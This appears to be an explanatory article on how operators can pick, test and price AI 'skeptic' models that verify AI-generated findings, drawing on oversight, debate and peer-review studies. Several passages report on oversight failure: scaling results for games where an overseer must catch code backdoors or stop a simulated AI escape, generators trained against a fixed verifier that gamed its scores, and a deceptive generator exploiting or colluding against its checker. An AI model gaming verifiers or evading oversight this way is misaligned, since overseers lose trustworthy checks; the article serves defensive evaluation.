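| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Programming | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
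| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points |

In the three successful pairings, the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The difference in solving ability doesn't explain which pairings succeeded, since it was about nine points for both the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair. Elasky and colleagues found that the skeptic helped only when it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone.

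The judge also had to check what the skeptic said. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. For gpt-oss-20b, this fell from 67 to 82% when the generator was unopposed to 16 to 31% when there was also a skeptic, because the judge tended to summarize the arguments instead of testing them. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis. An operator can test it with little effort by comparing the skeptic and the judge on findings whose truth is known, and by reading a few of the judge's verdicts.

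A single objection worked as well as a longer argument. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable difference when they removed the rebuttals, and Kenton and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from using three rounds instead of one.

In the successful pairings, a judge that heard the skeptic was within three points of the skeptic's own accuracy, so an operator could have used the skeptic's verdicts directly and done about as well. A weaker judge is more useful when a person has to make the decision, or when the skeptic has been told to attack everything, because its objections are then weak evidence of its own verdict.

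### How success changes with the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight becomes less effective as the overseer falls further behind the model it oversees. They paired models in four games, with one acting as a guard and the other trying to defeat it. In debate, the guard was the judge. In the other games, it had to identify a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, spot a backdoor in code, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. They rated each model in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They then related these ratings to the models' general ability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

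With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the simulated escape. The debate rate is close to chance, because a judge that guessed would be right half the time. All four rates fell further as the stronger system improved.

How fast they fell depended on the game. Stronger models judged debates better but weren't noticeably better at winning them, so an operator could gain by upgrading the judge. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. This differs from Zhou and colleagues' finding about honest mistakes, although the backdoors were simple and often obvious to humans.

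Engels and colleagues also studied whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large gap in ability. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks the next. Suppose an overseer would beat an opponent of equal general ability 91% of the time, a lead of 400 rating points in the game, but has to oversee a model with 400 points more general ability. If game ratings rise in step with general ability, the overseer loses its lead and succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a second intermediate model lowers this to 56%, because all three checks must succeed. When the overseen model would have the advantage even at equal ability, a single check is best.

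These percentages suggest that an arrangement tested with a small gap may fail with a larger one. They don't predict how often a skeptic will catch a false finding today, because they come from lines fitted to games between models from 2025 or earlier.

### Pooling weak verifiers

An operator may have access to many weak models, but taking a majority vote helps little if most of them are too lenient, as Jain and colleagues' judges were. The operator can instead give more weight to the better models, but it is hard to identify them without a large set of findings already known to be true or false.

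*Weaver*, a method that Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimates this from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers err independently, the share of answers that both accept is:

share both accept = *bk*₁*k*₂ + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)

Here *b* is the base rate and *k* and *c* are the verifiers' keep and catch rates. The operator can count the left-hand side without knowing which answers are correct. Each verifier's own acceptance rate gives another equation, the one Jain and colleagues used to estimate a base rate. Three verifiers have six unknown rates and yield six equations, so the operator can solve for the rates given an estimate of *b*. Weaver estimated *b* from a labelled sample of about 1% of the data, then discarded the least useful verifiers and calculated how likely each answer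 was to be correct.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times. Up to 33 open models, none much larger than Llama 3.3 70B, scored the answers so that the system could pick one. The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| How the system picked an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
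| Highest average score from ten leading scoring models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect selector | 91.9% |

A plain average did little better than taking the first answer, because it weighted poor and good verifiers equally. When the generator and all the verifiers had 8 billion parameters or fewer, Weaver also did well, with 70.0% accuracy compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer.

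Part of this success comes from the task, which was to pick the best of 100 answers to a question. Weaver could do that even if all its scores were too high. Someone with a single bug report has no alternatives to compare it with, so they need its score to be accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe a refinement that groups questions by the share of generated answers that were correct, but an operator wouldn't know that share for new findings.

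The equations also assume that verifiers make errors independently. If five verifiers share a mistaken belief, they will agree with one another unusually often, and the method can overestimate their accuracy and give them more weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to shared errors on hard questions. Asking the same verifier for more scores helped less than adding a different one.

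### Training a skeptic

Special training can make a skeptic better at finding faults than its general ability would suggest, but only if the reward is well designed. A model rewarded for every fault it reports will learn to invent faults. Rewarding agreement with the correct verdict may instead make the model too lenient, because if 90% of the training examples are sound, accepting everything gets 90% of the reward. Using equal numbers of sound and faulty examples removes this incentive but doesn't ensure that the model rejects work for the right reasons.

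In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) addressed part of this problem by paying programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, noting whether each critique found the known bug and whether it raised invented or trivial ones. These ratings supplied the reward for training a critic based on GPT-4.

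The trained critic found more of the planted bugs than programmers from the same pool, who took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a larger model without the critic training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match it. A developer with no larger model available could therefore gain a lot from this kind of training. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

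Even after the training, models that caught more real bugs also invented more, and the researchers built a search procedure that let them choose how to balance the two. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

Shao and colleagues trained the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade proofs, rewarding it according to how close its grades came to experts' grades of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low grade and citing an imaginary error. To prevent this, they trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgment, so a correct grade with invented faults earned little.

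The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. The second model both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that this model scores highly. However, confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues relied on this to replace the experts altogether in the last two rounds of training. They had the verifier examine each new proof many times, kept the objections that most of the second-stage checks confirmed, and used the results as labels.

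In *FALCA*, Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to use a skeptic. One agent, the searcher, proposes candidate answers to a question with many conditions. Separate falsifiers, which use the same small model in a fresh context, search for evidence against each candidate. They return a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", and list the conditions the candidate violates, the conditions still unresolved, and suggested further searches. The searcher drops rejected candidates and investigates the unresolved conditions. In one case, the searcher had settled on the company Alibaba, but a falsifier reported that the year of its stock market listing and two details about its finance chief did not fit. The searcher then found the right answer, VNET.

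| System, based on Qwen3.5-4B | Average score on five search benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no falsifier | 51.8 |
| Untrained, with falsifier | 55.5 |
| Trained, with falsifier | 64.7 |
| Trained, no falsifier | 52.8 |

The trained system also beat the untrained 9-billion-parameter version with a falsifier, which scored 57.9. Without training, the benefit was uneven, with more than half of the 3.7-point gain coming from one benchmark and the score falling on another. The larger gain came when the searcher had learned to respond to objections, and it nearly disappeared when the searcher received no objections.

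The reward depended partly on whether the final answer was correct, which should discourage both invented objections and easy approval, since either can misdirect the search. But it also depended on ratings of individual steps by a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. That larger model also summarized web pages for the agents, so the finished system doesn't rely on the small model alone. Dou and colleagues measured final answers, so their results don't show how many true candidates the falsifiers rejected or how many false ones they missed.

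### When the generator is selected or trained to pass

A skeptic becomes less reliable once an operator uses its verdicts to choose among many candidate findings, because selecting for high scores favours both good findings and bad ones whose flaws the skeptic misses.

Reddy M and Karmakar calculated the effect for a simple case. A generator produces *N* candidates, a verifier scores them, and the operator keeps the one with the highest score. If true quality and the verifier's score both follow bell curves and have correlation *ρ*, then on average:

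quality of the chosen candidate = *ρ* × (highest of *N* scores)

The highest of 4,096 scores is, on average, about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting the top candidate with a perfect verifier improves quality by about 3.6 standard deviations. A verifier whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality improves it by only about 1.8, and in the simulation it achieved 50.2% of the perfect verifier's gain. A perfect verifier would need only about 18 candidates to match that gain.

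Real verifiers can be much worse than this formula suggests. In one test, the candidates were short programs, and the verifier judged them by surface features without running them. Its correlation with the truth was about 0.5, but at 4,096 candidates it delivered only 32% of the gain. In a simpler setting, the chosen programs improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse. At 2,048 candidates they scored 0.10 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for programs selected by running them. The verifier's own scores kept rising throughout, so an operator watching only those scores would have missed the decline.

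Real model judges did better than expected, achieving 74% of the possible gain from 32 attempts at coding problems with a correlation of only about 0.12. Overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to how useful a skeptic will be. The skeptic needs to tell good candidates from bad among those it rates highest, and an operator can measure that ability only by checking some of those candidates.

A judge can overrate code even when the generator isn't prompted to impress it. When Reddy M and Karmakar prompted a model to write code that would impress the judge, the judge's scores did not go up. But among ordinary attempts, made without that prompt, they could pick out programs that the judge had overrated by 0.53.

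Training applies the same pressure more strongly. When the researchers trained a generator to score well with a fixed verifier, the verifier's scores rose while the programs' performance on real tests fell by 90%. Updating the verifier during training with a limited number of real test results preserved six times as much performance, and worked better than using the same number of labels from a model judge.

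An operator can create this pressure by accident, without training anything. Suppose an agent keeps proposing solutions to a problem it can't solve, and the skeptic catches 85% of false ones. After ten independent attempts, there is an 80% chance at least one false solution has gotten past the skeptic. The record of a finding should therefore include the number of earlier versions the skeptic rejected. If the generator saw the objections and revised its work to meet them, the last check should come from a test or a skeptic that wasn't used in the revisions.

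Most of the experiments described here assume a generator that makes honest mistakes. As partial exceptions, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues assigned some debaters the wrong answer, and Engels and colleagues told models to deceive their overseers. But these models were following instructions, and Kenton and colleagues note that training for honesty may have made theirs less effective at arguing for wrong answers. A generator that was trying to get a false finding accepted could exploit the skeptic's weaknesses, and two copies of it in a debate might cooperate instead of exposing each other. A catch rate measured on honest mistakes is weak evidence of how well a skeptic would catch deliberate deception. Random checks against fixed records and proofs checked in Lean are safer against such a generator, because their results don't depend on its intentions.

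## Choosing the skeptic's tier by measurement and cost

A skeptic's catch rate depends on the generator, the prompt and the kind of finding, so rates from someone else's study are a poor basis for choosing one. An operator has to test the candidates on the kind of findings the skeptic will check, then estimate what each candidate's mistakes would cost.

### Testing the candidates

The whole procedure has six steps:

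1. Collect past findings that people or tests have already shown to be true or false.
2. Add *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes planted in otherwise sound findings.
3. Run every candidate skeptic on the same findings, with the prompt, tools and evidence that it would have in use.
4. Calculate each candidate's keep and catch rates, with a margin of error.
5. Put a price on each kind of mistake and choose the candidate with the lowest total cost.
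6. Once the skeptic is in use, have someone check a random sample of the findings it rejected as well as the ones that survived.

Old bug reports are a good source of known outcomes because maintainers have fixed some and dismissed others, but these decisions can be wrong. When DoorDash built a benchmark for its code reviewer, it found that people had often missed valid issues or accepted weak claims, according to ZenML, which collects accounts of AI systems in use. The team went back to the evidence wherever its sources disagreed. To check suspect problems in a coding benchmark, OpenAI had agents with access to the code run tests and examine failed attempts. A researcher made the final judgment after several independent repeats.

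Seeded errors help when the operator has few known false findings. In the shop example, the operator could take the confirmed finding that 14 orders are missing and change the number to 41. The altered version tests the catch rate, and the original tests the keep rate.

Measuring both rates takes a fair number of examples. If a skeptic catches 85 of 100 false findings, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 77% to 91%. Narrowing that to about five points on either side takes roughly 200 false findings, and measuring the keep rate requires a separate sample of true findings. Ten errors planted in one document provide less information than ten in separate documents, because a skeptic that misreads the document may miss them all.

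In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole papers, since errors in the same paper may not be independent. Claude Opus 4.7 with detailed instructions caught 53.3% of the astrophysics errors, plus or minus 9.1 points. Treating every error as independent would have given a margin of about 7.3 points.

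The same study shows why each candidate model needs to be tested with the prompt it will use in deployment. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. With 978 lines of instructions, the figures were 61.3%, 53.3% and 37.3%. An operator who tested with the short prompt but deployed the long one would have greatly overestimated the differences between the models.

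A skeptic that has access to a tool won't necessarily use it. Claude Code could download the papers that an astrophysics paper cited, but it never did, and it caught 26.7% of the citation errors. A system that had to read every cited paper caught 46.7%. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, requiring the system to read the cited papers gave no advantage, so a result from one field may not hold in another.

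Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, offers a direct comparison of tiers and prices. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had models and two commercial services review them. Here are some of the results:

| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
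| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink (commercial service) | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |

Among Anthropic's models, Sonnet did as well as the more expensive Opus. Gemini 3 Flash caught half as many errors as GPT-5.5 at about a seventy-fifth of the price. The test was too small for differences of a few errors to mean much, and Litvak did not measure false alarms.

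Running one model three times found no additional errors, but pooling all the general-purpose models caught 91. The nine configurations that Litvak lists cost only about $1.90 per paper in total, but they made about 320 comments per paper, including duplicates. Even at a minute per comment, someone would need more than five hours to sort them.

An operator who tries dozens of candidate skeptics should retest the winner on findings held back from the first comparison, because the top score among that many is usually partly due to luck.

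### CRED

The most extensive test of this kind comes from economics. An AI system at the University of Zurich wrote 1,000 papers between January and April 2026, each evaluating a policy such as a tax or a subsidy. Having economists review them all would have cost too much, so *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested whether AI models could do it.

They began with CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a codebook of the errors that such a paper can contain. Their benchmark measures recall, the share of known errors of these kinds that a verifier detects. If the finding is "this paper contains no serious error", the verifier's catch rate is its recall on papers with a single error. Errors of kinds that the codebook omits don't affect the score.

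Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 80 configurations on single errors. The first reasoning models, which appeared about eighteen months before the study, caught about 30% of the errors. The best models caught five in six by February 2026, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in July.

Prices fell just as quickly. The lowest price for 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 in a year, and the lowest price for 20% recall fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months. A choice of tier can therefore be out of date within months, but an operator who keeps the test set can repeat the comparison at little cost. Combinations of mostly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were also very cost-effective, and Litvak's pooled results are consistent with this.

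The 99% figure applies to one known error at a time. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error, as bad papers usually do. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used 18 configurations to test this and 10 to test whether repeated runs gave the same results, but neither group included all the newest models. Finding one of several serious errors is enough if the operator only needs to know whether to reject a paper, but not if the author will fix the reported error and resubmit.

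The verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable to show when a paper could go without human review. Sending only the uncertain cases to a larger model to save money may therefore leave errors uncaught, because the small model may report high confidence even when it misses an error.

Recall doesn't count false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision by having an expert judge the reported errors, but they used Codex 5.5 at high effort, which was the leader when they chose it. Their precision result therefore can't be combined with the 99% recall of a later model.

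They then ran an AI verifier on the 1,000 papers. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842, according to an article in *The Economist* quoted in Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026). Some of these errors may not be real. But even if the verifier caught 99% of papers with a severe error and wrongly flagged half of those without one, about 70% of the papers would still contain a severe error, by the equation that Jain and colleagues used to estimate a base rate. The verifier's mistakes would matter much more for deciding which papers to trust or discard than for estimating how many contain severe errors.

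### What seeded errors miss

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, he deleted the preregistration disclosures and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, they could have tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but no system asked about this. A test that plants only wrong numbers and false statements won't reveal this weakness. In the shop example, the operator could delete the log entry showing that a clean-up job had run, then see whether the skeptic asks what else might have removed the orders.

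Seeded errors can be too easy as well. Models caught nearly everything in Litvak's first set, so he had to rewrite it several times. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors at three levels of severity, from a small slip to an obvious contradiction. Their strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle ones and more of the others. A single catch rate therefore depends on how subtle the planted errors are.

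A skeptic's overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. A skeptic that catches 90% of wrong numbers and 30% of omissions will catch 60% of the errors in a test with equal shares of both, but only 42% of the generator's real errors if four out of five of those are omissions. Litvak spread the errors in his test evenly over the categories because nobody knows how common each kind is in published papers. An operator with a record of past false findings can do better by calculating a catch rate for each kind of error and weighting it by how often that kind occurs.

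Tests on natural errors avoid some of these problems. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 91 errors that led to the correction or retraction of 83 published papers, and none of the models it tested caught more than about 21%. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, GPT-5 found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts planted, while in *FLAWS* (2025) it located only 39.1% of inserted errors, even with ten guesses per paper. A catch rate can therefore depend heavily on who built the test. We can't conclude that natural errors are harder to catch, though, because the tests used different papers and the models are now old.

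Collections of natural errors are also biased, because corrected papers contain only errors that somebody noticed. A skeptic could do well on such a collection and still miss everything that people miss. In an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda on economic theory papers, also mentioned in Cowen's quotation, AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but could not reliably replace the human judgment needed to locate it.

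Measuring the keep rate is also difficult, because documents without planted errors may contain real ones, as many of Farrag's supposedly correct programs did. When GPT-5 reviewed 50 papers without planted errors, the researchers judged 136 of its 196 objections to be correct. Someone therefore has to check whether such objections are correct before calculating the rate.

Zubeldia and colleagues used panels of models and mechanical checks for this, and found that fewer than 10% of most systems' objections to unaltered papers were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These percentages of objections can't replace a keep rate, which is a percentage of findings. If the rule allows no errors, one false objection in a list of twenty may be enough to get a sound paper rejected.

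### Pricing the mistakes

A skeptic can let a false finding survive, which wastes the time of whoever acts on it, or it can reject a true one, which loses whatever the finding was worth. With base rate *b*, keep rate *k* and catch rate *c*:

cost per finding = skeptic's price + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)*F* + *b*(1 − *k*)*L*

*F* is the harm done by a false survivor, and *L* is the value lost when a true finding is rejected, minus the effort saved by not reading it. The base rate has to come from the operator's real findings, because a test set may be built so that half its items are false.

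Suppose an operator has 1,000 findings, of which 200 are true, and each false finding that gets past the skeptic wastes $50 of an engineer's time. A small model costs $0.10 per finding and has a catch rate of 0.60 and a keep rate of 0.90. A large model costs $2 per finding and has rates of 0.85 and 0.95. The operator could also run the small model first and the large one only on the survivors. These figures are illustrative, and the column for the combination assumes that the two models err independently.

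| | Small model | Large model | Small, then large | Keep everything | Discard everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the checks | $100 | $2,000 | $1,100 | $0 | $0 |
| False survivors | 320 | 120 | 48 | 800 | 0 |
| Lost true findings | 20 | 10 | 29 | 0 | 200 |
| Total if a lost finding costs $400 | $24,100 | $12,000 | $15,100 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Total if a lost finding costs $50 | $17,100 | $8,500 | $4,950 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
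| Total if both mistakes cost $1 | $440 | $2,130 | $1,177 | $800 | $200 |

When a lost finding costs $400, the large model is the best choice even though it costs 20 times as much to run as the small model. It saves an average of $10 per finding by letting fewer false ones through and $4 by losing fewer true ones. That is a total saving of $14 per finding, and the large model costs $1.90 more per finding to run.

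The small model is clearly cheaper overall when each kind of mistake costs $1, because an operator using the large model would pay $2 to avoid errors that cost less than that. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the large model is cheaper overall only when each mistake costs about $9 or more.

The last two rows show that discarding every finding can be cheaper than using a skeptic. When a lost finding costs $50, discarding everything is cheaper than using the small model, because only 36% of the findings that survive its check are true. A surviving finding is worth acting on only if its chance of being true exceeds *F* / (*F* + *L*). That threshold is 50% here and 11% when a lost finding costs $400. If both mistakes cost $1, discarding everything is cheaper than any check in the table, though findings worth so little probably weren't worth generating.

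Trębacz gives a similar formula for deciding whether OpenAI's code reviewer should show a comment to a programmer. The expected savings from a correct comment have to exceed the cost of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. OpenAI gave up some recall for precision because programmers stop using a reviewer they find noisy. The cost of a false survivor may therefore rise as they become more common. If engineers start ignoring the reports, the operator loses the true findings as well, and a fixed estimate of $50 per false survivor is too low.

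The operator should also check whether uncertainty in the rates could change the choice. Suppose each rate in the example comes from 100 test findings. With a lost finding at $400, the large model still costs less than the small one if their catch rates are 77% and 69% respectively, the ends of the two intervals least favourable to the large model. The choice between the large model and the combination is less certain. The interval for the small model's keep rate extends to 94.5%, and at that rate the combination would cost about $11,700, slightly less than the large model alone. Adding true findings to the test would help the operator decide between these two much more than adding false ones.

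### Using two tiers in stages

Running a small model first saves money because the large one has fewer findings to check. In the example, the small model removes half of them for $100, so the large model's check costs $1,000 instead of $2,000. The combination also lets through fewer false findings than either model alone. But it loses more true ones, because the small model rejects 20 and the large model rejects another nine. The combination is therefore cheaper than the large model alone only when a lost true finding costs less than about $237.

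Shared errors reduce the benefit. In the extreme case, the small model makes every mistake that the large model makes. The combination then lets through 120 false findings, as many as the large model alone, and loses 20 true ones. If each lost finding costs $50, the total rises from $4,950 to $8,100, only $400 less than using the large model for everything. The operator can measure how much the errors overlap by running both models on the whole test set and counting the false findings that both accept.

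If missing a true finding would be very expensive, as with a serious vulnerability, the large model should instead review the findings that the small one rejected, and the operator should drop a finding only if both models reject it. If the two models' errors are independent, this loses one true finding out of 200 but lets through 392 false ones. It becomes cheaper than using the large model alone once a lost true finding costs more than about $1,400.

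### Auditing a skeptic in use

Reviewing only the survivors would not show the operator which true findings the skeptic has rejected, such as the lcms2 flaw in Agarwal's campaign.

The number of lost findings is hard to estimate because they are rare among the rejections. The large model in the example rejects 690 findings, and only 10 of them are true. A random sample of 50 rejections has almost an even chance of containing no true findings. If the operator checks 100 rejections and finds 2 true ones, the best estimate is that the skeptic lost about 14, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 49. With about 190 true findings among the survivors, the keep rate could be from 80% to 99%.

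An operator can narrow this range by sampling more heavily where lost findings are likely, such as rejections where two skeptics disagreed or the skeptic gave no checkable evidence. The estimate must then give these cases less weight, in proportion to how heavily the operator sampled them. The auditor should judge each finding before seeing the skeptic's verdict, since a confident refutation can sway people too.

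### Tier assignments in deployed systems

Companies differ widely in how capable a model they use to check AI-generated findings. Slack uses a stronger model to check findings than to produce them. Its *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes a system for investigating security alerts in which inexpensive "expert" models search logs and report findings, a mid-priced "critic" reviews them, and the most expensive model directs the investigation. In one case, the critic found an exposed credential in the same evidence an expert had used to rate the handling of passwords and keys as secure.

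Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* explains that a stronger critic stays affordable because it reads only the experts' findings and whatever evidence it chooses to inspect, while the experts have to read large amounts of data. The critic rated slightly more than a quarter of 170,000 findings below "plausible". Slack does not report how many of those ratings were right, so these figures can't show whether the stronger critic is worth its price.

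Other companies use a cheaper model as the checker. Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, had GPT-4o mini check every comment from its code reviewer against the changed code and filter out the incorrect ones. The question is narrow, the evidence is at hand, and a mistake usually does little harm. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes reviewers at Uber overloaded by the growing volume of AI-assisted code. Uber tested several pairings of models on labelled examples, and the best had Claude Sonnet 4 write the comments and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, grade them. Replacing o4-mini with GPT-4.1 lowered F1 by 4.5 points, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered Code Review System at Scale*.

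AI Engineer (2026) reports that by 2026 Uber's system was making about 25,000 comments a week at 60% lower cost than a simple version, and that programmers acted on 67% of them. That percentage doesn't measure the grader's keep rate or catch rate, because programmers may act on a wrong comment when that is easier than arguing, and they can't act on a correct comment that the grader removed.

DoorDash uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a "scout" and the higher-tier Claude Opus 4.8 as the reviewer. On 105 test cases, this pair reported 504 real problems, with a recall of 53.6% and a precision of 87.0% after weighting. It cost $3.91 per code change, or about $0.81 per real problem. GPT-5.5 without a scout found 164 problems, with a recall of 30.7%. Because the two setups use different models, we can't tell from this comparison how much the scout contributes.

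Accounts conflict on how Anthropic's code-review plugin assigns model tiers. *Code Review*, Anthropic's page for the plugin, says that five reviewers examine a change independently, that the system scores each finding from 0 to 100, and that by default it posts only those scoring at least 80, but it doesn't name the models. besthub.dev, a third-party site, describes a version in which Claude Sonnet reviews and the smaller Claude Haiku scores. A similar set of instructions on skills.sh instead has Claude Opus validate suspected bugs and Sonnet validate breaches of a project's written rules. The skills.sh arrangement matches the tier to the kind of claim. Checking whether code breaks a written rule mostly means comparing two texts, while judging a suspected bug may require working out what the program does.

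Anthropic also sells a more thorough service, described in its *Code Review* documentation. Several agents look for different kinds of fault, and a further step then checks each candidate against the code's actual behaviour. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, so if reviews prevent one serious fault in every 50 changes, each prevented fault has to save about $1,000 to cover the cost. A local version lets the user adjust effort instead of the tier. At low and medium effort it reports only the most certain findings, while at higher settings it covers more and may include doubtful ones.

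*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the service's findings as incorrect, and that the share of the company's code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. These figures come from the vendor, and engineers may not mark every wrong comment. The figures also don't count real faults that the service missed or that its verification step removed.

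At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code, though Trębacz and colleagues trained it separately for reviewing. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that the company's coding agent writes by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. In a test on serious faults that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a large share using a small fraction of the compute spent writing the code. When the researchers reduced its compute further, its recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. An equal-tier skeptic can evidently be useful, but an operator who tests it only on human work may give it too little compute.

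The OpenAI team also warns that programmers may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. These accounts show that a smaller, equal or stronger checker can work well enough for a company to keep using it. Only Uber's account directly compares different checkers for the same generator. The table below combines that limited experience with the cost calculations and the experiments in earlier sections, and each choice in it is a first candidate for an operator to test.

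| Condition | First choice to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program, database query or proof checker can settle the claim | A practical test, run by any skeptic that can use it correctly | The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the finding is |
| The claim is narrow, the evidence is at hand, and mistakes are cheap | Smaller model | A better one may cost more than the mistakes it prevents |
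| There are many findings, most are false, and losing a true one costs little | Smaller model first, stronger model on the survivors | The stronger model has fewer findings to read |
| Nothing stronger is available, or a higher tier shows no measurable gain | Equal model in a fresh context | Extra money is better spent on tools, evidence or varied prompts |
| Mistakes are expensive, and a higher tier measurably improves the rates | Stronger model | Its price is usually small beside the cost of the mistakes |
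| Losing a true finding would be extremely expensive | Smaller model first, stronger model on the rejections | A finding is dropped only if both models reject it |
| Two candidates are about equally accurate, and one shares many of the generator's errors | The candidate from a different family, if its measured overlap is lower | It is more likely to catch what the generator got wrong |
| The claim depends on a fact that none of the models reliably knows | A document search or an expert | More reasoning can't supply the missing fact |
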